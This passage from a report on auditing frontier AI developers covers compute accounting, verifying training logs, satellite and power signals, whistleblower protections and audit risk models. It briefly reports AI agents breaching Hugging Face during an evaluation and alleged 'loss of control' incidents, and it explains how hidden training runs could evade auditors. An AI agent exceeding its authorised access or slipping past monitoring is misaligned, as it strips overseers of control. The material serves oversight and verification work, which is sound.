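| Questionnaire answer | The auditor | We made no other training run above 10^25 FLOP this quarter | An account of every chip-hour in the quarter |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the published documents are not enough by themselves, because public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation and outsiders can't tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

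An auditor can check most of the claims in the table by asking for a few specific records. The questionnaire answer is much harder to check because the developer is denying that something happened, and the auditor can confirm a denial only by accounting for everything that did happen.

### Compute accounting, step by step

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use compute accounting to prove such a denial. The developer would show what each of its workloads was and that together they use all the capacity of its data centres, leaving none for a forbidden run.

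Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second, and the auditor wants to account for a 90-day quarter. The auditor first lists the chips from inventories and cloud contracts, then estimates how much work they could have done:

100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 40% × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The 40% is the utilisation, the average share of peak speed that the chips reach. The auditor then adds up every use the developer has reported, including training runs, evaluations and service to customers. If these come to 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, subtracting them leaves about 3 × 10^25 FLOP with no stated use. That is three times the EU threshold for presuming systemic risk, so it would be enough to train an undeclared model above the threshold.

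The gap may also be imaginary, because the 40% was an estimate.

| Average utilisation | Capacity over the quarter (FLOP) | Left after reported uses of 2.8 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.7 × 10^26 | Less than nothing: the reported uses exceed the capacity |
| 36% | 2.8 × 10^26 | About zero |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 45% | 3.5 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^25 |

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, puts the usual utilisation in language model training between 20% and 60%, so a range of 35% to 45% is not especially pessimistic. In this example, each percentage point of average utilisation across 100,000 chips over three months equals 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. An auditor would therefore need to know that average to within about 1.3 percentage points to rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP from the totals alone.

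The compute reported for each use is uncertain too. A developer can estimate a run's compute from chips and hours, or from parameters and training tokens using the rule of thumb given earlier. The JRC compared 23 pairs of such estimates and found that the two figures in a pair differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. EU rules tolerate an error of up to 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Thirty per cent of 2.8 × 10^26 is 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eight times the threshold, so a tolerance that is reasonable for deciding whether a model falls under the law is far too loose for finding a missing run.

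An honest developer could also leave a large remainder by following the EU's counting rules. In its guidelines on these duties, the European Commission (2025) tells providers to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data that they later discarded. They need not count evaluations, or experiments that only taught the staff something. An auditor who subtracts the declared training compute from capacity will therefore find unexplained work at any company that does research. The questionnaire has to cover all uses of the chips, with separate lines for abandoned runs, experiments, evaluations, customer service, internal use, repairs and idle time.

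Total figures aren't enough to check a developer's disclosures, so the auditor has to ask for job-level logs from the scheduler. The auditor can then count chip-hours, which don't depend on an assumed utilisation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise states that a data centre should be able to show that it has too few unverified chip-hours left for a violation.

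The quarter in the example contains 216 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 3.2% of the total. That is equivalent to using the whole fleet for just under three days, or 3,200 chips for the entire quarter. An auditor could choose several weeks and clusters and ask for every job that ran there. If the sample is fair and the logs account for all but 0.5% of its chip-hours, an unexplained run of this size is unlikely. If 5% is unaccounted for, the auditor has good reason to ask for more weeks. Even a fair sample can miss a run that used the whole fleet for three days, so the number of weeks sampled also matters.

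Collecting every log from every chip would be very cumbersome. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, something fails roughly every half hour. The JRC suggests that regulators accept summary figures such as average utilisation and total running time, but the example shows that an auditor can conclude little from such averages. A sensible compromise is to take summary figures for the whole quarter and full logs for the chosen weeks, provided the company doesn't know in advance which weeks will be chosen.

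### Checking the log itself

A job-level log can contain mistakes or alterations, so the auditor checks it against records that other people wrote.

Cloud bills are the easiest records to compare with a developer's disclosures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the survey of verification methods cited earlier, rates them as usable today because providers already collect them to charge customers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose using them to audit how much compute foreign cloud companies supply to each customer. The cloud provider would add up each customer's jobs, check the total against the chip-hours it billed, and report twice a year to the American export-control agency or to accredited auditors. They rate the method's effectiveness as medium. Customers can split their work among several providers, so the providers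 would probably have to share information, as banks do to catch fraud. The provider would also do the calculations itself, and Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that suppliers could falsify the documents behind most of their methods. An auditor inside a frontier developer is in a stronger position because they can compare the bill with the developer's own records, but chips that the developer owns generate no bill.

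Electricity records give a rougher check. The run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP described earlier takes about 83 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, or roughly 117 gigawatt-hours at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. If the developer's EU documentation reported 40 gigawatt-hours, or if the utility's meter showed a nearly idle site during the weeks in question, the auditor could raise a specific discrepancy. The auditor could conclude much less from high power use, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has published a false positive rate for detecting AI training from power data.

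Network records can help identify the type of work. Chips that train one model together exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals, and the cloud operator can see how much traffic passes between them. Classifiers that combine network traffic with power use and chip activity have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. However, these results come from cooperative settings, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, and researchers have not systematically tested the classifiers on deliberately disguised workloads.

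Checkpoints let the auditor compare the log with the model itself. A 69-day run should leave a series of checkpoints whose step numbers rise in line with the chip-hours in the log. If the log shows a month of work between two checkpoints but the step numbers rise by only a week's worth, the run may have crashed and restarted, or the chips may have been used for something else. The engineers who ran it can usually explain which happened, and their incident tickets should match their explanation.

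The most direct check is to repeat part of the training. The auditor picks two consecutive checkpoints, loads the first, trains the model on the same batches of data in the same order with the same settings, and compares the result with the second. The two won't match exactly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. *SciCheck*, a November 2026 scheme for scientists who verify each other's training runs, accounts for this by measuring the mismatch relative to how far the parameters moved during the segment. The mismatch should be much larger if the developer reported the wrong data or never ran the segment than if rounding is the only cause.

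Re-running even one per cent of the frontier run above would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about five weeks on 1,000 H100s, so an auditor would repeat only a few short segments. The auditor would also need the model's architecture, code and training data. METR couldn't re-run segments at Anthropic under its current agreement, which excludes the architecture. The developer and the auditor would also both have to trust the computers used for the repeat run, because those computers would hold the developer's secrets and produce the auditor's result. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order", though they have rival governments in mind. A locked room with a few racks of chips might be enough for a company and its auditor.

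A successful re-run shows that the declared work took place, but gives no information about other work on other chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides verification into checking that declared uses are what the developer claims and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Re-running helps with the first check, but the auditor still needs compute accounting for the second.

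### Shavit's scheme and proof of training data

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model, combines these ideas into a three-part scheme. The scheme is meant to let governments verify that nobody is using large numbers of AI chips for a forbidden training run, without having to read everyone's code.

Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory for inspectors to retrieve later. The developer keeps a training transcript for every run, which records the data, settings and checkpoints someone would need to reproduce it. Governments track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody can stockpile them outside the system. Inspectors then examine a sample of chips, ask the developer which training run produced each snapshot, and repeat parts of that run to test the answer. A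 large run leaves traces on thousands of chips over several weeks, so a fairly small sample has a good chance of including at least one of them.

Shavit's scheme can detect undeclared runs because the inspector starts from the chips. A snapshot that matches no transcript is evidence of such a run, whatever the developer's list of jobs contains. In ordinary accounting, the auditor starts from that list and may not know what is missing from it. The scheme's weakness is that it depends on chips with secure logging software that an inspector can trust, and on a reliable register of chip owners.

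A verifier also needs a way to tell whether a training transcript is real or invented. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier of which data produced a given set of weights. One of the paper's methods requires the developer to commit in advance to the random numbers used in training, so that it can't choose convenient ones afterwards. Another works because a model briefly performs a little better on examples it has just seen. By testing successive checkpoints on the declared data, a verifier can check whether this improvement appears for each batch at the right time, without repeating the training.

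*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) points out a gap in that test: the marks can all appear in the right order even if the developer also trained the model on data it never declared. Liu and Sharma report that such methods detect additions poorly. They were promoting a rival method, but the objection seems sound, and it matters to an auditor because a dishonest developer would want to keep such data out of the record.

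### What is feasible in late 2026

Recent schemes make a developer commit to its records while training is under way. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer divides the run into short segments and saves the weights at the start and end of each, along with a list of the data batches used. After each pass through the data, it posts a hash of the saved files to a shared ledger. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files. The developer can then delete everything except the segments drawn for checking, which greatly reduces the storage needed. If it later rewrites a segment, the files will no longer match the posted hash.

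Liu and Sharma go further and record every training step. Their software takes compact fingerprints of the parameters before and after each step, adds them to a signed chain of records, and repeats randomly chosen steps to check that they followed the declared procedure. On a model with 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Earlier systems based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify a calculation without seeing its contents, were far slower. One took nearly a second per step on a model with 10 million parameters.

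The results are encouraging, but a trillion-parameter model is 500 times larger than the biggest one tested. If the overhead were the same at that scale, the 69-day run could take up to 82 days, and a company would want a strong reason to tie up 50,000 chips for another 13 days. The faster version also assumes that the trainer can't tamper with a disguised program running on the trainer's own computers. That assumption may be good enough for researchers who want to show that their results are honest, but auditors should be more cautious when a company has thousands of engineers and billions of dollars at stake.

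Hardware that can securely measure its own use is further away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to get them into wide enough use. On that timetable, they would be in wide enough use between late 2031 and 2034. H100s already count their operations, but the counters were built for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware. Baker and colleagues list further unsolved problems, including how to recognise code and data designed to pass a partial re-run, and how to predict the best utilisation and power draw for a given workload. Better predictions of utilisation would considerably narrow the range in the worked example.

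Auditors can currently compare job logs with bills and meter readings, test checkpoints, interview the people who ran the jobs and, if the company agrees, rerun a few segments of those jobs. These checks should catch errors, careless omissions and crude falsification, but they all depend on records from the company or its suppliers. The EU, US and UK have all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of them had an independent technical means of verifying those figures.

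### What complete books leave out

If the auditor can account for every chip-hour and all the records agree, the developer has shown that it did not use its declared chips for a large undeclared training run. This is valuable, but compute is only a rough guide to danger, and a developer with complete records can still be taking serious risks.

Some important training uses too little compute to notice in the logs, especially in the later stages, known as post-training. The JRC worked through one such stage for Tülu 405B, an openly documented model. In this stage, the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original training. At the speed assumed in the worked example, that is about 350 chip-hours out of 216 million. The average benchmark score rose only from 58.2 to 61.2, but the JRC warns that methods like this can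 greatly strengthen particular abilities, possibly including dangerous ones. It nonetheless suggests that developers need not itemise techniques that together make up less than 20% of a model's training compute, unless the regulator asks. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, that exemption would cover up to 2.4 × 10^25. Auditors will not find a small post-training run by looking for missing chip-hours, so it is better for them to check the checkpoint registry and test the released model.

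The accounts also have to cover every site. Training has usually taken place in a few large data centres because the chips need fast connections, but methods for spreading a run across many sites are improving. Scher and Thiergart warn that several facilities with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, and that inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small sites. An auditor who accounts for the compute at only one site could see a modest job there and no sign that it was part of a larger run. Accounting for compute across the whole company would solve this for declared sites, but auditors need evidence from outside the company to find undeclared ones.

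The largest gap may be inference, the running of a finished model, when a company uses it for research. Improving a model can take a lot of inference. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, learned from games against itself, and the JRC calculates that choosing each move took about 540 times as much compute as training on it. The EU would count that inference because it fed directly into training. But if AI agents spend a month writing code and testing ideas for the next model, their work can look much the same in a compute log as answering customers' questions. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs to know which accounts sent the requests and what the agents were told to do. The internal-use summaries required by SB 53 are the closest disclosure, but they cover the company's assessment of the risk and don't have to state how much compute was used.

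Compute accounting would not have revealed the July breach of Hugging Face either. Even a complete and accurate log would have listed the agents' jobs as an evaluation that OpenAI had authorised, so an auditor would have needed the agents' transcripts to see that anything was wrong.

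## Using outside signals to decide where to look

Auditors need outside signals to find a data centre that the developer never declared. An outside signal is evidence that doesn't come from the developer's official statements, such as a satellite image or an employee's report.

An outside signal can move a declared site or record up the auditor's list. If the local utility reports that a supposedly idle hall is drawing 60 megawatts, the auditor has a reason to go there first. A signal can also add an undeclared site or record to the list. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), nuclear inspectors look for undeclared facilities partly by following tips from national intelligence agencies.

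### Satellite and thermal images

Large AI data centres are hard to hide from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research institute finds and measures them without special access. Its researchers look for cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found newly cleared land with likely buildings, and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

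They then estimate the site's size from its cooling:

power of the computers = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other heat.

Dividing a data centre's power capacity by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network, gives a rough number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

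Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI calculates that its estimate of the computers' power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the figures the researchers had for comparison, but they had tuned the model partly on those same figures, so that range probably understates its error. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. The model once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

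If a hall holds 50,000 chips, an estimate that can be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction could fall anywhere from about 36,000 to 70,000. An auditor could not use such an estimate to detect 10,000 undeclared chips in a declared hall, but could easily notice that an entire campus was missing from the developer's list.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Coverage has grown quickly from the 15% of frontier AI chips cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The missing capacity isn't necessarily secret, since Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute.

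Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The hidden 10^25 FLOP run in the compute accounting example needs only 3,200 chips for three months. At 1.4 kilowatts each, those chips would draw about 4.5 megawatts, so a satellite search could easily miss a building that held only them.

Satellite images also show little about what a building is for. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Scher and Thiergart consider satellite images unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Thermal images can help show whether a site is running, because a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day, but they don't identify the tenant. Epoch AI notes that the arrangements between AI companies and the owners of particular sites are often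 secret.

A determined party could hide a site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site could support training runs on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions. The best time to detect one is during construction, because few factories make the pressure vessels and ship-tracking data shows where cable-laying ships go. Underground sites would be much easier to maintain, and their builders could pass off the digging as mining. The study is about governments that break a treaty. A company that depends on lenders, landlords and local permits would probably find either kind of site much harder to hide.

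### Power, chips and suppliers

Auditors can use permits to find a data centre before it is finished. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often lists the owner, the address and the number of buildings planned. Generator capacity roughly indicates peak power demand, though some of the largest sites now have much less backup capacity than their peak demand. Plans also change, and some local governments don't put permits online. A request for a grid connection is weaker evidence, because a company may approach several utilities about a project it will build only once.

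Combining sources helps in estimating how much power a site uses. Epoch AI found six sources for Stargate Abilene, a Texas site built for OpenAI, and they implied between 139 and 190 megawatts per building. The researchers settled on an estimate of 147 megawatts.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues caution in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that measuring a running data centre's electricity use may reveal only large violations. They add that an owner could disguise the demand by putting the data centre inside a power plant.

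Chip sales data can show that a company owns more chips than it declared. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Sales data may not show which building the chips are in, and a developer that rents its chips won't appear as the owner. Customs records can reveal a surge of chip imports into a region with no declared site large enough to use them, but Wasil and colleagues note that a violator could evade this check by using older or locally made chips.

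Suppliers sometimes publish details that a developer has not. Crusoe, which built the Abilene site, gave the site's power capacity and number of chips in an impact report. A cloud operator's bills would give an auditor more detail, but they aren't public. Auditors can also buy data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells companies a satellite-based model of data centres, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

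Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as supplements that are less robust than their main verification methods. That ranking is fair for proving a violation, but cheap, approximate evidence is often good enough for choosing which site to visit.

### Public incidents and unusual product behaviour

A public incident gives an auditor a date, a system and often a victim with its own server logs. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the breach of Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The figure is an allegation, but an auditor could ask for the incident ticket and transcripts for each case and check which ones OpenAI's staff noticed at the time. Incident counts are a poor way to compare developers, since one that watches its agents closely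 will find and report more failures than one that doesn't.

A product may also behave in ways that its documentation doesn't explain. If a chatbot without web access can discuss events after its stated training cut-off, the company has probably trained it further, and the auditor can ask for the log of that training run. A sudden improvement in skill is weaker evidence of further training, because the company may instead be giving the model more computing time for each answer.

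### How much two signals prove together

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a signal should change an auditor's suspicion:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal if there is a violation ÷ chance of the signal if there isn't).

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 2% chance that a site hosts an unreported training run. Unexplained power growth appears at 80% of sites with such a run and 10% of sites without one. An employee reports a hidden run at 50% of sites that have one and 1% of sites that don't. The table applies these invented figures to 1,000 sites.

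| Evidence at the site | Sites with a hidden run | Sites without one | Chance of a hidden run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Power growth | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Power growth and a report, if independent | 8 | About 1 | 89% |
| Power growth and a report, if every report comes from a site with power growth | 10 | About 10 | About 50% |

Power growth makes a hidden run much more likely, but 98 of the 114 sites that show it have no hidden run. Power growth alone therefore justifies a request for records but perhaps not a visit. If there is also a report about the site, the chance of a hidden run rises to 89%, which would justify sending a team. But an auditor who visited only the sites with both signals would miss 12 of the 20 hidden runs.

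The 89% figure is correct only if the signals are independent, so that an employee at an innocent site is no more likely to report a hidden run if the site's power use has grown. This is doubtful, because someone who sees new transformers arrive without explanation may suspect a secret project and report it. In the extreme case, shown in the last row, all the reports, including the mistaken ones, come from sites with power growth. The chance is then about 50%, the same as for a report alone, because the reports already reflect the power growth. The auditor should therefore ask how the employee knows. An engineer who saw the job in the scheduler has evidence that does not depend on the site's power growth.

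Auditors would also have to guess the likelihoods, because there is no set of confirmed hidden runs to estimate them from. If employees at innocent sites made mistaken reports 5% of the time, the two signals would give a probability of 62%, even if the signals were independent.

### Employee reports and the law

Employees can tell an auditor about things that leave no trace outside the company, such as a test that managers cancelled. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives. The members wrote, citing The New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. An auditor who had heard that warning would have had good reason to start with the monitoring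 records for those tests.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but think their effect is uncertain because it depends largely on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The law can make it safer for them to speak up.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would not cover a technician who noticed an undeclared cluster. California's general whistleblower law might protect the technician if they told a public authority about a suspected breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal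 reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

SB 53 protects employees who report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The main gap for audits is that this list does not include outside auditors.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as current employees. It has applied to reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026. People may report to a public authority without going through the company first, and the AI Office has an online tool for anonymous reports. An employer that punishes someone who made a report has to prove that it had other grounds. The directive also lets companies appoint an outsider to run their internal reporting channel, and its preamble mentions auditors as a possibility, so a developer could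 make its auditor an official recipient of reports. However, a researcher employed in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on the directive.

Neither law provides rewards for information, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which information from three people led to a $415 million settlement with Merrill Lynch and $83 million in awards.

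### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI was investigating a leak about the design of its models and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had exchanged disappearing messages on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face investigation. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters.

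Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals from OpenAI to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that the only reason the company gave him was how he communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

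Wang's case was different. She said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says she had been given the access for recruiting, had asked for it to be removed, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message by accident.

OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement on 9 October, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also described a "significant breach of trust" beyond what was in the letter, and said OpenAI would remain extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the statement at length. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not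 approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She added that the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself, which makes the reason Wang says she was given harder to understand.

The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in stopping leaks of its model designs, and may have evidence it can't publish without revealing those designs. But it hasn't given enough detail for anyone to check its account, and the researchers have an obvious interest in having theirs believed.

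An auditor can leave open whether OpenAI retaliated, because the quality of the tips depends on what the remaining staff believe. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that had retaliated would have a strong incentive to deny it, so OpenAI's denial may not reassure staff much. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. His account is second-hand and he is involved in the dispute, but it is plausible. Wang worried that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

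When employees are afraid to speak up, the auditor receives fewer reports and also learns less from hearing nothing. In the worked example, a site with power growth had a 14% chance of hiding a run. If employees at a site hiding a run speak up half the time, hearing nothing lowers that chance to about 8%, and the auditor can reasonably look elsewhere. If fear cuts their reporting rate to 5%, hearing nothing barely changes the chance. Fear also varies between teams. Reports will come mostly from teams whose managers tolerate criticism, which may steer the auditor away from the teams that most need attention.

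Access rules can have a similar effect. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI requires assessors to involve the company before speaking substantively with any employee who approaches them without prior approval, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That largely rules out confidential tips, though OpenAI says assessors may ask to speak to other employees. Another term, reported by thezvi, bars Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently. This term is easier to defend because it keeps rumours out of the report while still letting Apollo follow up on what it hears. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in the restricted categories.

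Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would help no matter which account of the dismissals is correct, because honest employees would know what they may say and OpenAI could show when someone had broken the rules. The House Democrats went further and asked OpenAI to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They requested answers by 13 November.

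### False alarms, malicious tips and small sites

Most signals have innocent explanations. A site's power use may grow because a new tenant has moved in or hot weather has increased the need for cooling. Each false alarm takes time from the rest of the audit, and repeated ones may make the developer less willing to cooperate.

Some tips may be deliberately false. A rival could send one to cause trouble for the developer, and a dishonest developer could send one to make auditors waste a visit. EU law discourages this by protecting only people who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true and by requiring penalties for knowingly false reports. Auditors can also favour tips with details that are easy to check, such as a job number and a date, and test them against a single record before investigating further. But if only four people knew about that job, asking for its record could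 expose the source, so it is safer to request all the logs for that week.

Outside signals mostly point to large sites, because small ones need less power, employ fewer people and look like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, finding hidden capacity will become impractical before tracking new chips or monitoring known sites does. A small post-training run inside a declared data centre may produce no outside signal except an employee's report or a change in the released model. An auditor who relied only on signals could visit a large site such as Abilene every year and never see a rented room with 3,000 chips, so auditors should spend some of their time on sites and records that no signal has pointed to.

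## Ranking facilities and records by risk

Most sites and records never produce an outside signal, so an auditor with only a few weeks needs another way to decide which to inspect first. In risk-based selection, the auditor focuses on the places where a serious problem is most likely and would do the most harm. The alternative is to audit every department in rotation. Gomez and colleagues base their plan for AI developers' internal auditors on risk, and the board approves a list of audits for the months ahead. Financial auditors and drug inspectors already rank sites by risk, and their rules are public.

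### Materiality

Before ranking facilities and records, an auditor has to decide how large a problem must be to count as material, meaning that it could change the judgment of someone who relies on the audit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, uses the Supreme Court's test in its standard *AS 2105*. Under that test, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very probably think it significantly changed the total mix of information. The auditor must express this threshold as a sum of money, and set a lower sum for accounts where small errors matter more, such as those recording deals that involve a conflict of interest.

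An auditor checking compute could borrow the EU threshold and treat 10^25 unexplained FLOP as material. The limit for each site would have to be much lower, because even with half that amount unexplained at each, ten sites would have a total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained. IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), which covers audits of groups of companies, calls this aggregation risk and requires a lower limit for each part of the group than for the whole. The separate limits may still add up to more than the group's limit, which is reasonable for honest errors because they are unlikely to reach the maximum everywhere at once. But a developer hiding a training run could spread it evenly, just under the limit at each site, so an auditor who suspects deception should set site limits that add up to no more than 10^25 FLOP.

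Many serious problems at an AI developer, such as someone switching off an agent's monitoring for an hour, can't be expressed as an amount and compared with a limit. The PCAOB acknowledges that auditors ordinarily can't design procedures to find misstatements that matter only for qualitative reasons. In AI audits, qualitative problems may be the most important findings, so auditors should write down in advance what would count as one. Examples are an internal agent with unmonitored internet access, or a release that went ahead before its safety tests had finished.

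### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the risk that an auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong. PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) explains it through three other risks. Inherent risk is how likely a material error is to arise before anyone considers the company's controls. Control risk is the chance that those controls fail to prevent the error or catch it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own procedures miss it as well. Auditors often multiply them:

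audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

The auditor can't change the first two, which depend on the company, so the usual method is to set a target for audit risk and work out how much detection risk is acceptable. With a target of 5%, an inherent risk of 0.8 and a control risk of 0.5, the answer is

0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125.

The auditor can therefore accept a one-in-eight chance of missing a material error. In 1,000 such audits, an error would arise in 800 and get past the company's controls in 400. The auditor would find 350 of these and miss 50, which is 5% of all the audits. Someone reading a clean report faces a higher risk, 7.7%, because only 650 of the reports would be clean and 50 of those would be wrong.

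The acceptable detection risk would fall to about 0.06 if the company had no working controls, and rise to 0.625 if its controls caught nine errors in ten. In the second case, a few light tests might be enough.

The appendix to PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard on sampling, divides detection risk between broad checks, such as comparing totals, and tests of individual items. For example, if a comparison of compute totals had a 50% chance of missing a hidden run and tests of individual jobs had a 25% chance, the overall detection risk would be 12.5%.

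| Term | Meaning at an AI developer | What it would take to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | The chance that, without safeguards, an agent causes serious harm or staff start a run that nobody declares | Counts of such events across many comparable models and companies |
| Control risk | The chance that monitoring, access limits and release reviews don't stop it | Planting known failures and counting how many the company catches |
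| Detection risk | The chance that the auditor's choice of logs, transcripts and interviews misses it | Planting failures that the auditor doesn't know about, or having a second team repeat the audit |

Nobody appears to have published a measured value for any of these at a frontier developer. There are few such companies, serious events are rare, and old figures soon stop applying. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. METR's estimate of how complete its transcripts were is useful for assessing detection risk, but only for one incident.

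Financial auditors mostly rely on judgment for these figures too. The PCAOB labels the inputs in its worked table as the auditor's subjective assessments, and warns that the model leaves out some relevant factors. The model also treats the risks as independent, which is doubtful at an AI company. Managers who would rush a release past the safety team may also decide which minutes the auditor sees. Control risk and detection risk would then rise together, and an auditor who had estimated them separately would be too confident. The model is better for comparing places than for calculating a probability. If one team has more dangerous models and weaker controls than another, the auditor needs more evidence from that team.

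### How group auditors choose subsidiaries

A large company's accounts combine figures from many subsidiaries, branches and divisions, which auditors call components. Auditors used to choose among them mainly by size. According to *Auditing groups*, from the English and Welsh accountants' institute (ICAEW), a component above a certain percentage of the group's assets or revenue would get a full audit, while smaller ones might get only limited checks. A revised auditing standard, which applies to financial periods starting on or after 15 December 2023, emphasises that a material error can come from a component of any size. A newly acquired business that is proving hard to integrate may be riskier than a large, stable one.

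IAASB's *ISA 600 Group Audits Factsheet* divides planning into three decisions: what work to do, which components to do it at, and who should do it. Under the standard, auditors use their judgment to choose the components. Factors that may influence the choice include recent acquisitions and major changes, unusual transactions, unexpected movements in the figures, and errors found in earlier audits. The auditor also considers whether the planned work will produce enough evidence about every important type of transaction.

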